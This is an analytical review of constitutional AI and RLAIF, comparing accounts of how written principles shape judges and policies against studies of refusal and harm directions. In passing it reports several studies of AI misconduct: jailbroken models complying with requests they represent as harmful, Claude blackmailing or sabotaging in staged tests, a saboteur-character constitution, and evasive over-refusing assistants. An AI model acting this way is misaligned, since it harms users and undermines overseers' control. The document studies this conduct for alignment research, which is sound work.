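For helpfulness and harmlessness, each item claimed that one of two responses was "more helpful and harmless" than the other, and the model labelled the claim true or false. When Llama 3.1 70B judged these claims one at a time with a carefully designed prompt, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on its own coherent labels, it agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after fine-tuning on human labels and 65.2% on GPT-4o's labels. Each human training label came from a single annotator, so the human supervision in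 this comparison was fairly noisy.

This supports the latent-value account's claim that pretraining already provides the relevant knowledge. It fits less well with the idea that naming a value in the prompt is enough to elicit that knowledge. Young could reply that consistent examples shift v_c in a way that a bare instruction does not. The linear model allows this but doesn't predict it.

The contradiction rule was essential for these preference labels. Without it, the search nearly always gave every item the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The rule is not enough on its own, because reversing every label in a consistent set adds no contradictions. In an example from Wen and colleagues, what the model has learned about the word "harmless" should lead it to favour the set in which honesty is more harmless than lying. The task description therefore acts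 as a very short constitution.

Wen and colleagues also tested a case where the model lacks the relevant concept. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than chance. A constitution could have stated the preference, and Wen and colleagues propose combining the methods by having the model label which of two responses follows a given principle more closely, while people check that it understood the principle as intended.

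In their largest experiment, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs under the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest". An assistant trained on these labels scored about as well overall as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model from the same company graded both assistants, so the result may partly reflect a shared standard for good answers.

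Consistency is an imperfect guide to values because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training on relations between answers because some faults don't show in any single answer. For example, a model that flatters its users may give each of them a reasonable-looking answer but contradict itself from one user to the next. They describe self-improvement as making a model's behaviour agree with its own evaluations. But a model could also reach agreement by evaluating its bad behaviour more favourably, and they note that consistency training has increased flattery in some controlled experiments. RLAIF with a frozen judge can't make the evaluations more lenient, because training changes only the policy.

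### When the reward is simpler than the policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask a related question: why can fitting a reward model to human preferences and using it to rank new responses work better than running DPO on the same preferences? The reward model adds no information about what people want. They prove that, under idealised conditions, both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same preferences. In practice, however, using the reward model raised the win rate of Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

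One explanation is that the rule for recognising a good response can be simpler than the policy for producing one. In a maze, a few comparisons between paths are enough to learn that good paths reach the exit without crossing walls, whereas learning the best policy directly takes examples of which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule.

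The researchers tested this by removing the difference in difficulty between generating and judging. When the model wrote two-word summaries, the detour improved the win rate by about one point at most. It didn't help when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, since a model that has memorised the reference can produce the ideal answer as easily as it can recognise it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against extra practice as the explanation for the original gain.

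This account does not explain how a model could judge well, because the preferences in the experiments came from people, GPT-4o or the overlap measure. It does suggest that the generation-judgment gap arises because a judge reads a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each word before it knows how the response will end. Young's linear model does not represent this difference, because the score ⟨h, v_c⟩ and the trained log-probability ⟨h, w + λv_c⟩ are equally simple functions of the finished response.

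Foresight is probably not the main obstacle to harmlessness, though, since Bai and colleagues' assistant could already write a harmless reply when asked. The simpler-reward account better explains how a modest number of judgments can change behaviour on so many prompts than why the assistant gave harmful answers in the first place.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Scale is one point of disagreement. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much larger than the policy picked summaries no better than small ones, whereas Young expects larger judges to encode values more accurately. Both can be true, because Swamy and colleagues changed the size of the model that learned from the labels, not the quality of the labels. Lee and colleagues changed the size of the judge and found that, after correcting for length, small and large judges produced equally good summarisers. Wen and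 colleagues did find an effect of scale. With 5,000 self-labelled pairs, accuracy on a test of reward models rose from 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The clearest test would change only the principle in the judge's prompt and keep the policy, sampled responses and training method fixed. Likelihood sharpening predicts the same results for every principle, even if the principle is to choose the more harmful answer. Any difference between principles would therefore rule it out as a complete explanation, but it could still account for some of the gain under every principle. The table shows what each account predicts in its simplest form, and assumes for the latent-value account that w tracks value poorly.

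| Account | Change the constitution | Remove it | Use a larger model | Judge answers jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent values | The gain follows v_c and can turn negative | Most of the gain disappears | Better judgments, if the model encodes values better | No gain unless the added context changes v_c |
| Likelihood sharpening | No change | No change | Good answers are easier to find, but there may be less left to gain | No gain, since it scores each response alone |
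| Coherence | Labels follow any principle the model understands well | Labels follow whatever pattern is most predictable | Better labels, because the model predicts better | A clear gain |
| Simpler reward | Training works best for principles that are easy to check | No prediction | Little gain from a larger reward model if the labels stay the same | No prediction |
| Results so far | Asking only about harm changes models' verdicts in *ManagerBench* | Likelihood alone helps on some reasoning tasks; *Self-Improvement in Language Models* has no test on harm | Mixed: better self-labelling for Wen and colleagues, no gain from larger reward models for Swamy and colleagues | Coherent labels brought Llama from near chance to 68.0% on preferences, though fine-tuning contributed |

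## Do models store values as directions that a prompt can reach?

The latent-value account makes three claims about the inside of a model. The first is that researchers can read how good a response is from the model's activations. The second is that a judge given a constitution relies on that information for its verdicts. The third is that training on those verdicts makes the policy's own writing depend on the same information. These claims are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence concerns only the first.

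A property can be readable from a model's activations without affecting the model's output. A vector with thousands of entries contains information about nearly everything in a text, including many things that don't influence the next word. Experiments that change the activations and watch what the model does are therefore more informative than experiments that only read them.

### A direction that controls refusal

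Young's main empirical support comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the average activations of chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, and treated the difference as a direction. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found such a direction that largely controlled refusals. When they removed it from Llama-3 8B's activations, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, while scores on most general tests barely changed. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that poses can strain the body.

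So the direction affects behaviour, at least in chat models. But for the latent-value account to be right, pretraining must create the value direction, and later training must only connect it to the output. Young writes that researchers can find the refusal direction "even in base models".

The evidence for this is an appendix in which Arditi and colleagues compared the direction from each of four chat models with activations in the corresponding base model. Harmful instructions had a high cosine similarity with the direction and harmless ones a low similarity, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists. This is reasonable, but they did not look for a direction in the base models independently or test the effect of changing the base models' activations. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets,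 so they probably differed in topic and style as well as in harm. The appendix therefore shows only that base models already separate the two sets of instructions along this direction.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the comparison in the other direction. They extracted a refusal direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tried it on the finished chat model. Adding it made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the chat model's own direction. After they removed it, the chat model still refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after they removed the chat model's own direction. The base model's direction also had very low cosine similarity with the chat model's. (They picked the layer and position where each direction worked best, so some of the dissimilarity may come from comparing different layers.)

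The two results are compatible. A base model may distinguish harmful requests along the direction that the chat model later uses for refusing, even if a different direction best controls the base model's own occasional refusals. The base direction also worked fairly well on an intermediate model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Something that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is therefore present before safety training, but later training changes how it controls refusal, so it is too strong to say simply that the refusal direction "exists before safety training".

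Du and colleagues found much better evidence of continuity for truth. They estimated a truthfulness direction from simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. The base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own direction did, differing by less than four percentage points on six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as using the chat model's own. This is close to what the latent-value account requires, since the direction came from pretraining and the model's judgments depended on it. However, the result concerns easy facts and doesn't show that harm works the same way.

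### Why a refusal direction is not yet a value direction

Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their direction is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Refusing and being harmless are different properties of a reply. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one of their altered models corrected the claim, which was neither a refusal nor harmful. Another opened with a stock refusal phrase and then gave the harmful outline anyway. A refusal can also make a reply worse, as when a model declines to discuss yoga. So v* can't simply be the refusal direction, because then the best possible assistant would refuse everything.

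Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's capabilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others specific to each category. Since the common features are present both when a model refuses to help with a crime and when it refuses to answer an unclear question, they can hardly represent a judgment about harm.

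A representation of harmfulness is a better candidate, and there is evidence that models have one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction in the activations just after it. Their interventions indicated that the two are separate mechanisms. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also measured the two directions separately. In Llama 3.1 8B they were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers, and the same structure appeared across five model families.

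This is better evidence than the refusal direction for Young's idea that a model's knowledge can differ from its behavior. A jailbroken model that represents a request as harmful but complies anyway is a good example of the gap RLAIF is supposed to close.

However, most of these directions describe the request, while v* has to describe the reply. The judge in Young's model compares two replies to the same request, so only the difference between their representations matters. If a direction measures only how harmful the request is, its value is the same for both replies and cancels out. A model could therefore detect dangerous requests perfectly and still be unable to tell which of two replies to one of them is safer. *HARC* partly fills this gap by also constructing harm and refusal directions at response positions, on the hypothesis that the model may still recognise harm while producing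 it.

The value vectors in Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the refusal direction for the account's claim that models represent values before anyone trains them to act on those values. The vectors predate any training on the values. They come from contrasting responses to the same prompt, which largely removed whatever depended on the prompt alone. For the DPO runs, the researchers had first taught each model to follow instructions, using 19,748 examples from which they had filtered out anything relevant to the values.

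### The conjecture that values take up few dimensions

Young also conjectures that values are concentrated in a small part of representation space. Representations vary much more along some directions than others. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances along a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered from most to least variable (the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance matrix). The effective dimension is

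$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective dimension equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and it is close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the others. For example, suppose six directions have variances 8, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The variances sum to 16 and their squares sum to 84, so the effective dimension is 16²/84, or about 3.

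The conjecture is that nearly all of v* lies in the most variable directions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\langle v^*,u_i\rangle^2\approx\lVert v^*\rVert^2\quad\text{for } k=O(d_{\mathrm{eff}})$$

In the example, a value direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0) fits perfectly because it uses only the two most variable directions, but a value direction spread evenly over all six does not fit, because the three most variable directions account for only half of its squared length.

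This would matter for training because the model's own responses would differ more along high-variance directions, making values in those directions easier to improve. For small λ, the gain is λ times the variance along v*, if the judge scores responses exactly along v* and the policy's responses vary in the same way as representations in general. The gain is then 6.56λ for the value direction that fits the conjecture and λ for one along the least variable direction.

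Young offers this as a conjecture, without proof. It is hard to refute as written because O(d_eff) allows any constant multiple of the effective dimension, and in a single model a large enough multiple covers the whole space. The conjecture also rules nothing out if all directions have equal variance, as the main derivation assumes, so Young applies it to the representations before rescaling.

Young suggests, as one reason for the conjecture, that distinctions such as toxic versus non-toxic are common in pretraining text and so produce a lot of variance. This fits poorly with the account's explanation of the generation-judgment gap, which depends on value-relevant text being a small share of the corpus. If a harm coordinate is plus or minus 1 in 5% of the text and zero everywhere else, its variance is 0.05, a twentieth of what it would be if all text involved the distinction. Frequency alone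 would therefore not put values among the most variable directions, though they could still be there if the model represents them very strongly when they come up.

### What low-rank safety training measures

Apart from the refusal direction, the main support for the conjecture comes from Pan, Liu and colleagues' *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse requests disguised by various jailbreaks, and its score for harmful responses fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations before training to those after, and counted how many directions were needed to account for most of the change. They call this count the effective rank, which is different from Young's effective dimension.

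With fine-tuning on demonstrations, the rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 in the last layer, whereas with DPO it was still rising at the last layer. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to particular features of the jailbreaks, such as a hypothetical story or a mention of ChatGPT.

I do not think this can carry the weight that the conjecture puts on it.

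The starting model was already a safety-trained chat model, so the experiment measures a second round of training. Pan and colleagues point out that features the model already has, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear in the measured change. They take the rank of 1 in the early layers as a sign that training added no new directions there. They also trained for a single behaviour, and expect the rank to rise with more complex data and larger models.

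The theory also doesn't match the measurements. In Young's derivation, the representations stay fixed and training changes only how the policy weighs them, but Pan and colleagues measured changes in the representations. Even in the linear model, training on any one constitution adds one direction, λv_c, regardless of the constitution's content. Training with a judge that rewarded answers for mentioning cheese would also produce a rank-1 change. We would therefore expect a low-rank change from training towards any single goal, so finding one is little evidence of how many dimensions values occupy.

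Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide something like the missing control, though for weights, in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of what the models had learned than keeping a random part of the same size, for both mathematics and harmful answers. Any change to the weights along these directions seems to have a large effect.

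Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions of representation space, and conclude that no linear subspace contains safety alone. This is compatible with the refusal results, because overlapping subspaces can still contain separable points. On the map from the worked example, harmful and harmless answers can both spread in every direction across the same two-dimensional surface and still fall on opposite sides of a north-south line. A harm direction can therefore be readable even if safety has no subspace of its own. The overlap is harder to reconcile with Young's suggestion that developers could align a model by modifying a few directions, because changing those directions may change much else.

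### One direction or several?

Even refusal, the best-studied case, has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effect on the model's output instead of by comparing averages. They found cones, regions where any positive mixture of several basic directions also controls refusal. Their directions also had fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its score on a truthfulness test from 70.8 to 63.3, but removing an optimised one lowered it only to 67.9. The difference between two averages evidently includes other things along with refusal.

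They also showed that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Changing the activations along one can alter how the other affects refusal, because later layers process both together. The linear model does not account for such interactions.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that values more broadly lie along many related directions. They applied their method to 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations with users, and sorted the vectors into four groups: supporting people and relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and integrity. Among the 49 values that they trained models on with both methods, this grouping was better than two earlier taxonomies at predicting which ones would have similar effects on a model's behaviour, which would not be possible if all values lay along one direction.

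Young allows for several value directions in an appendix. The angle between two directions then affects how often a constitution improves both values. Suppose the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60° apart and the model's responses vary equally in every direction. In the plane containing both, a third of all possible constitution directions improve both values, a third worsen both and a third trade one for the other. Young says that most constitutions improve both whenever the angle is below 90°, but if constitution directions are drawn at random, fewer than half do at any angle above zero. Constitutions are not random, and a principle that mentions both values is more likely to improve both.

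### Do different models have the same map of values?

If pretraining is the source of value directions, models trained on similar text should arrange values in similar ways. For each model, Liu and colleagues measured how similar the vectors were for every pair of the 66 values, then compared these similarities across models. Across eight combinations of four base models and two training methods, the rank correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. Agreement between the Olmo and Qwen families was about as high as agreement within them.

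This fits the account well, with two reservations. The models wrote example responses for the same list of values, and similar examples would produce similar vectors however the models are organised internally. Models that learned from much the same internet could also have learned the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the map is good.

The same vectors predicted the effects of training far better than written descriptions of the values did. This is a slight problem for an account of constitutions, which consist of descriptions. Liu and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the descriptions were, so a judge may well extract more from the wording than that measure captures. But the result does mean that nobody can tell which direction a principle will pick out from which principles sound alike.

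### Do prompts reach these directions?

The evidence is weakest on this point. Young assumes that a prompt can activate a specific direction, and cites research on steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations by hand. That research shows what happens once the vector is added, but not that a sentence such as "choose the less harmful response" adds it or leads the judge to score answers by it.

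Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to this, how safety prompts affect the way models represent users' requests. Later researchers agree that the prompts shift the activations in a consistent direction, but they disagree about which direction it is. Du and colleagues describe it as the refusal direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues describe it as a harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' paper as an argument that harmfulness and refusal are distinct.

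Either way, a shift is not what the latent-value account requires. If a prompt moves the representations of both answers by the same vector a, then

$$(h_1+a)-(h_2+a)=h_1-h_2$$

and the judge's preference is unchanged. The shift might make a model more cautious about every request, which would be useful in a system prompt, but would not help it choose between two replies. A constitution has to change which direction the judge reads, or else spread good and bad answers further apart along a direction that it already reads.

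An incidental finding suggests that prompts about harm can work without the refusal direction. After Arditi and colleagues removed that direction from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. In Qwen 7B, the same prompt made almost no difference. So whether written principles have any effect seems to depend on the model, even when the wording is the same.

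Research on moral self-correction, in which a prompt asks a model to make its answer less harmful or biased, also bears on this question. But a better answer alone doesn't settle it, because the prompt might lead the model to use a representation of harm or might simply make cautious phrases more likely. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the activations with and without the instruction and then intervene on them, as Du and colleagues did for truth. The equivalent test for a constitutional judge would be to alter the harm direction while the judge compares two answers and see whether its verdict changes as expected.

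In at least one case, naming the value was not enough. The pretrained Llama model that Wen and colleagues tested judged helpfulness and harmlessness no better than chance until they fine-tuned it on its own coherent labels.

### Does training connect the direction to what the model writes?

The evidence here is better, though it comes from preference training in general, not RLAIF. Du and colleagues cite a study by Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) of how DPO makes a model less toxic. Training left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned many small offsets that bypass them. This resembles Young's formula, in which training adds λv_c and subtracts nothing from w. It may also help explain why the effect is fragile. Arditi and colleagues report that, in the same study, rescaling a few weights was enough to undo the change.

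Liu and colleagues found that models recovered more often from a reply that violated their trained values when the vectors for those values pointed in similar directions. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values each, then inserted a violating reply into a conversation and checked whether the model went back to following its values. Recovery had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the vectors and 0.12 with the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The second correlation was indistinguishable from chance.

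## How much does the wording of the constitution matter?

In the latent-value account, a constitution matters only because it changes how the judge scores answers. Different texts lead to different scoring functions, and training moves the policy towards answers that the resulting function scores highly. But the account does not model which text leads to which function, so the effects of wording have to be determined by experiment. Young acknowledges that the account therefore cannot explain why some constitutions work better than others.

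### The promptable set

Let F_c(h) be the score that the judge gives, under constitution c, to a response with representation h. Young defines the promptable set as all the scoring functions that some text could produce:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{F_c : c\in\mathcal{C}\}$$

where 𝒞 contains every possible constitution. If f(h) is the part of a response's true value that the representation captures, then for small λ the largest improvement that any wording could bring is

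$$\lambda\,\sup_{F\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),F(h)\big)$$

where sup picks out the highest covariance in the set, measured over the policy's own responses.

This limit is separate from encoding quality, ρ. A model could represent harm perfectly, so that ρ is 1, and still judge tone whenever a prompt asked about harm. No constitution would then help. Llama 3.1 70B may be a partial example, since Wen and colleagues got useful judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness from it by fine-tuning but not by prompting. Some other prompt might have worked, though. Finding a text that produces a function shows that the function is in the promptable set, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it isn't.

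The covariance also depends on how widely the judge's scores vary. A wording that makes the scores more extreme, but no more accurate, raises the predicted gain just as a weaker KL penalty would. A fair comparison between two wordings should therefore use the correlation between score and value.

A list of principles can work better than any single principle on it. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so their preference model learned something close to the average of the 16. If each principle's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true value and the errors were independent, the average of all 16 would have a correlation of 0.92. The real benefit is surely smaller, because one model applying similar principles will repeat many of its mistakes.

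### Rewording the same request

Lee and colleagues measured how the judge's prompt affected labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge, PaLM 2 L, and human raters picked the same response. For summaries, the short instructions asked only which summary was better. The detailed instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would.

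| Judge's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, reasoning before the verdict | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, reasoning before the verdict | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, with eight worked examples | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |

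The best prompt beat the short instructions by less than two points for summaries and helpfulness, and by 2.7 points for harmlessness. Changing only the wording, from short instructions to detailed ones, raised agreement by 1.3 points for summaries and 0.7 for harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 for helpfulness. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The only large effect came from adding eight worked examples, which cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

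Small differences in agreement might still matter after training. Lee and colleagues trained one summariser on verdicts from the short prompt and another on verdicts from the detailed prompt with reasoning. Raters preferred the second summariser 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. But the reward model trained on the short prompt's verdicts matched human preferences more often (77.9% against 74.2%). It is therefore doubtful that better agreement with people explains the better summaries, though a single pair of training runs can't settle the question.

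These prompts were all rewordings of the same request. The results suggest that a capable judge interprets an ordinary request much the same way however developers phrase it. They don't show what happens when the request itself changes.

### Changing what the principle asks for

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 principles from Anthropic's constitution, other AI research, public suggestions and psychology. Llama 3 8B used each principle to choose responses in 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, with a range of 51.1% to 62.5%.

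Much of that range probably reflects how relevant each principle was to the conversations being judged. The three lowest-scoring principles concerned relationships with users, medical advice and financial advice, which do not come up in most conversations, so they gave the judge little basis for a decision. For conversations about helpfulness, the best principle simply asked for the better answer and reached 68.5% agreement.

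Kyrychenko and colleagues found that principles describing what a response should do matched human choices more often than principles describing what it should avoid, with an odds ratio of 1.27. They describe this as 27% more likely, but the 27% increase is in the odds, not the probability. If a negative principle agreed with people 55% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 would raise that to about 61%. Principles about traits, such as being reliable, matched human choices slightly less often than principles about actions, with an odds ratio of 0.95. The researchers sorted existing principles into these categories instead of phrasing each one both ways, so the difference may come from content rather than wording. Many of the negative principles forbid something quite narrow.

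Principles that tended to favor the same responses formed six groups, which suggests that many different texts produce nearly the same scoring function. Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained one version of Llama 3 8B with 58 principles from Anthropic and another with 15 of them, chosen to avoid overlap. The model trained with 15 principles did better on a jailbreak-resistance test (0.679 against 0.580) and about as well on a misuse test (0.688 against 0.700).

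The trained models did not follow their constitutions especially well. Llama 3 8B, acting as judge, compared replies from before and after training under each of the 58 principles. On average, it chose the replies of the model trained on the full list only 45.5% of the time. That model won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but 24.7% on putting humanity first. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than broad ideals, though the lowest score, 23.3%, was for a negatively framed principle. Training on safety conversations may instead have made the model more cautious, and cautious replies may have scored worse under principles about friendliness or benefiting people. Both explanations are uncertain because the judge's agreement with human choices was modest.

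Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They tested whether a broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits, such as expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. An example from their general constitution is to choose the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. A 175-billion-parameter model judged the same pairs of responses under each constitution, and the researchers trained a preference model on each set of judgments.

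Changing only the constitution made a clear difference. The preference model trained under the general constitution was nearly as good as the specific model at penalising some of the traits, but when the trait was an AI's insistence on its own identity, it preferred the safer answer only about 60% of the time. It was better than the specific model at recognising ordinary harmful replies, which neither constitution mentioned directly. A broad principle apparently covers more cases, but less precisely.

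The general constitution was less general than its summary suggests, though. Under one of its nine sentences, the judge had to identify which response showed an AI putting humanity's good above its own interests. This criterion nearly names the traits in question, so the judge didn't have to infer from benevolence alone that seeking power is bad.

Kundu and colleagues also report that the general constitution seemed to work only when the preference model trained on the verdicts had 175 billion parameters. They varied only the size of this preference model and always used the largest model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that small judges misapply broad principles.

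### Constitutions that describe a character or give reasons

Constitutions have since become much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, whereas Bai and colleagues used a short list of instructions for choosing between answers. Most published experiments on these newer texts use them to write training examples, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a judge responds to wording.

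Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (*Open Character Training*, 2025) wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They gave a larger model the constitution and had it answer in character, then used DPO to train smaller models to prefer those answers to their own. They then also trained the smaller models on reflections and conversations that those models had written in their new character.

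The researchers measured the effect by asking each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, then having another model guess the choice from the reply. Two similar constitutions had similar but not identical effects. Both a "loving" character and one devoted to human flourishing moved away from traits such as arrogance. The flourishing character put more weight on ethics and was less inclined to flatter, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. Differences in content between constitutions can evidently survive training, even when most people would call the texts equally kind.

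The three trained models also became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait preferences rising from 0.44 to 0.87. The same larger model had written the preferred answers for all three and also guessed their traits, so the models may have converged on its reading of the text rather than on the text itself.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons matter as well as rules. They put Claude in staged situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction about openness and respect for rules, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. Claude declined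 the temptation in both sets, but in the second it more often reasoned about its ethics and values.

A third dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Claude first answered under a general instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote each answer using the relevant section. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. The improvement may have come from the specific text or just from writing a second draft. Kutasov and colleagues report no version in which Claude rewrote the answers without the constitution, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

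### Constitutions that make a model worse

If training follows whatever the judge rewards, a bad constitution should make a model worse. Young states a theorem that when pretraining text includes both pro-social and antisocial material, some constitution has a direction v_c that points away from true value, and training on verdicts based on that constitution lowers average value.

The proof assumes that some text can evoke a harmful direction, which is most of what it sets out to show, and then applies the improvement theorem with a negative sign. Antisocial material in the training data makes this assumption plausible but doesn't establish it, because a model can represent something that no prompt brings into its judgments. The last step also requires the policy's responses to vary equally in all directions. If they don't, the covariance between score and value has to be negative, and a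 direction pointing away from v* does not guarantee that.

The assumption is still very likely true, and Lee and colleagues' experiment provides some of the best evidence for it. Their harmlessness prompt asked the judge to choose the *most harmful* response. The reversed verdicts matched human preferences 72.1% of the time, and training on them made the policy less harmful. If the researchers had not reversed the labels, training with the same prompt would have rewarded harm. A judge that can follow "choose the less harmful response" can probably follow the opposite instruction, whether or not its pretraining text endorsed any bad behaviour.

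In Young's worked example, the harmful constitution has the direction (−0.8, 0.6). For the two answers four units apart, the judge now favours the harmful one by 3.2 points. The untrained policy favoured the harmless one by 0.4. After training at λ = 1, the harmful answer therefore leads by 2.8, and the share of harmless replies falls from 60% to about 6%.

Maiya and colleagues trained a "misaligned" character from a constitution for a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The resulting model showed a stronger preference for being argumentative and a weaker one for being remorseful. This confirms that a constitution can bring out bad conduct and that training can make it a habit, although the training signal came from the larger model's answers, not a judge's verdicts.

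Few people could exploit this, since they would need access to the training process. Young is more concerned about accidents, and suggests that principles such as "authenticity", "not being preachy" or "respecting user autonomy" might favour harmful answers. This is reasonable, because the least preachy answer to a dangerous request may well be one that simply complies. But Young offers no experiment, and the principle of not being preachy could improve a model like Bai and colleagues' over-trained assistants, which scolded their users. Whether the principle does harm depends on the answers the policy gives when training starts.

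Reading the text more carefully is unlikely to settle such cases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes sensible criteria for drafting a principle, including clarity, consistency with the other principles and resistance to people who would distort its intent. But Liu and colleagues found that written descriptions of values predicted the effects of training poorly, so a clear and well-meant principle could still move the model in a surprising direction.

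The covariance formula suggests that developers could check a new principle more directly by sampling pairs of answers from the policy, having the judge apply the principle to each pair, and asking people whether the chosen answers are more harmful than the rejected ones. If they are, training will probably make the model more harmful at first. A good result would be less conclusive, because the policy's answers change during training and a judge applying the same principle may select for different qualities in the new answers.

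### Several values at once

A principle can also improve one value at the expense of another. Kundu and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy under the general constitution with no human data on helpfulness. After about 250 steps, the policy became increasingly evasive, telling people to consult human experts instead of answering. It scored as the least harmful of their models on an automated measure, but crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. When the researchers added human comparisons for helpfulness, the policy became nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with standard Constitutional AI and still expressed much less desire for power or survival.

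In the linear model, each value i has its own direction v_i. If the policy's responses vary equally in every direction, a small amount of training improves all the values only when

$$\langle v_c, v_i\rangle>0\quad\text{for every } i$$

The directions that satisfy this condition form a cone. Each value improves under any constitution direction within 90° of the value's own direction. In the earlier example, helpfulness and harmlessness are 60° apart, so their ranges overlap by 120° and a third of the directions in their plane improve both.

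If the angle between the two values is θ, a constitution with a random direction has a (180° − θ)/360° chance of improving both. That chance is a quarter when the values are at right angles. It is higher than the chance of trading one value for the other only when θ is below 60°.

The cone shrinks quickly as values are added. If m values all lie 60° from one another, the share of directions that improve every one of them is 1/(m + 1), which is a quarter for three values and one in eleven for ten. Sometimes no direction improves every value, even when no two values are opposites. For example, if three values are spaced 120° apart in a plane, any direction that improves two of them makes the third worse.

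Developers don't choose constitutions at random, so these shares measure how much room there is for error, not how often constitutions fail. If the values are 60° apart, a constitution within 30° of helpfulness (a correlation of at least 0.87) is certain, to first order, not to reduce harmlessness. A constitution with a lower correlation could reduce it, even if its verdicts on helpfulness are right more than half the time.

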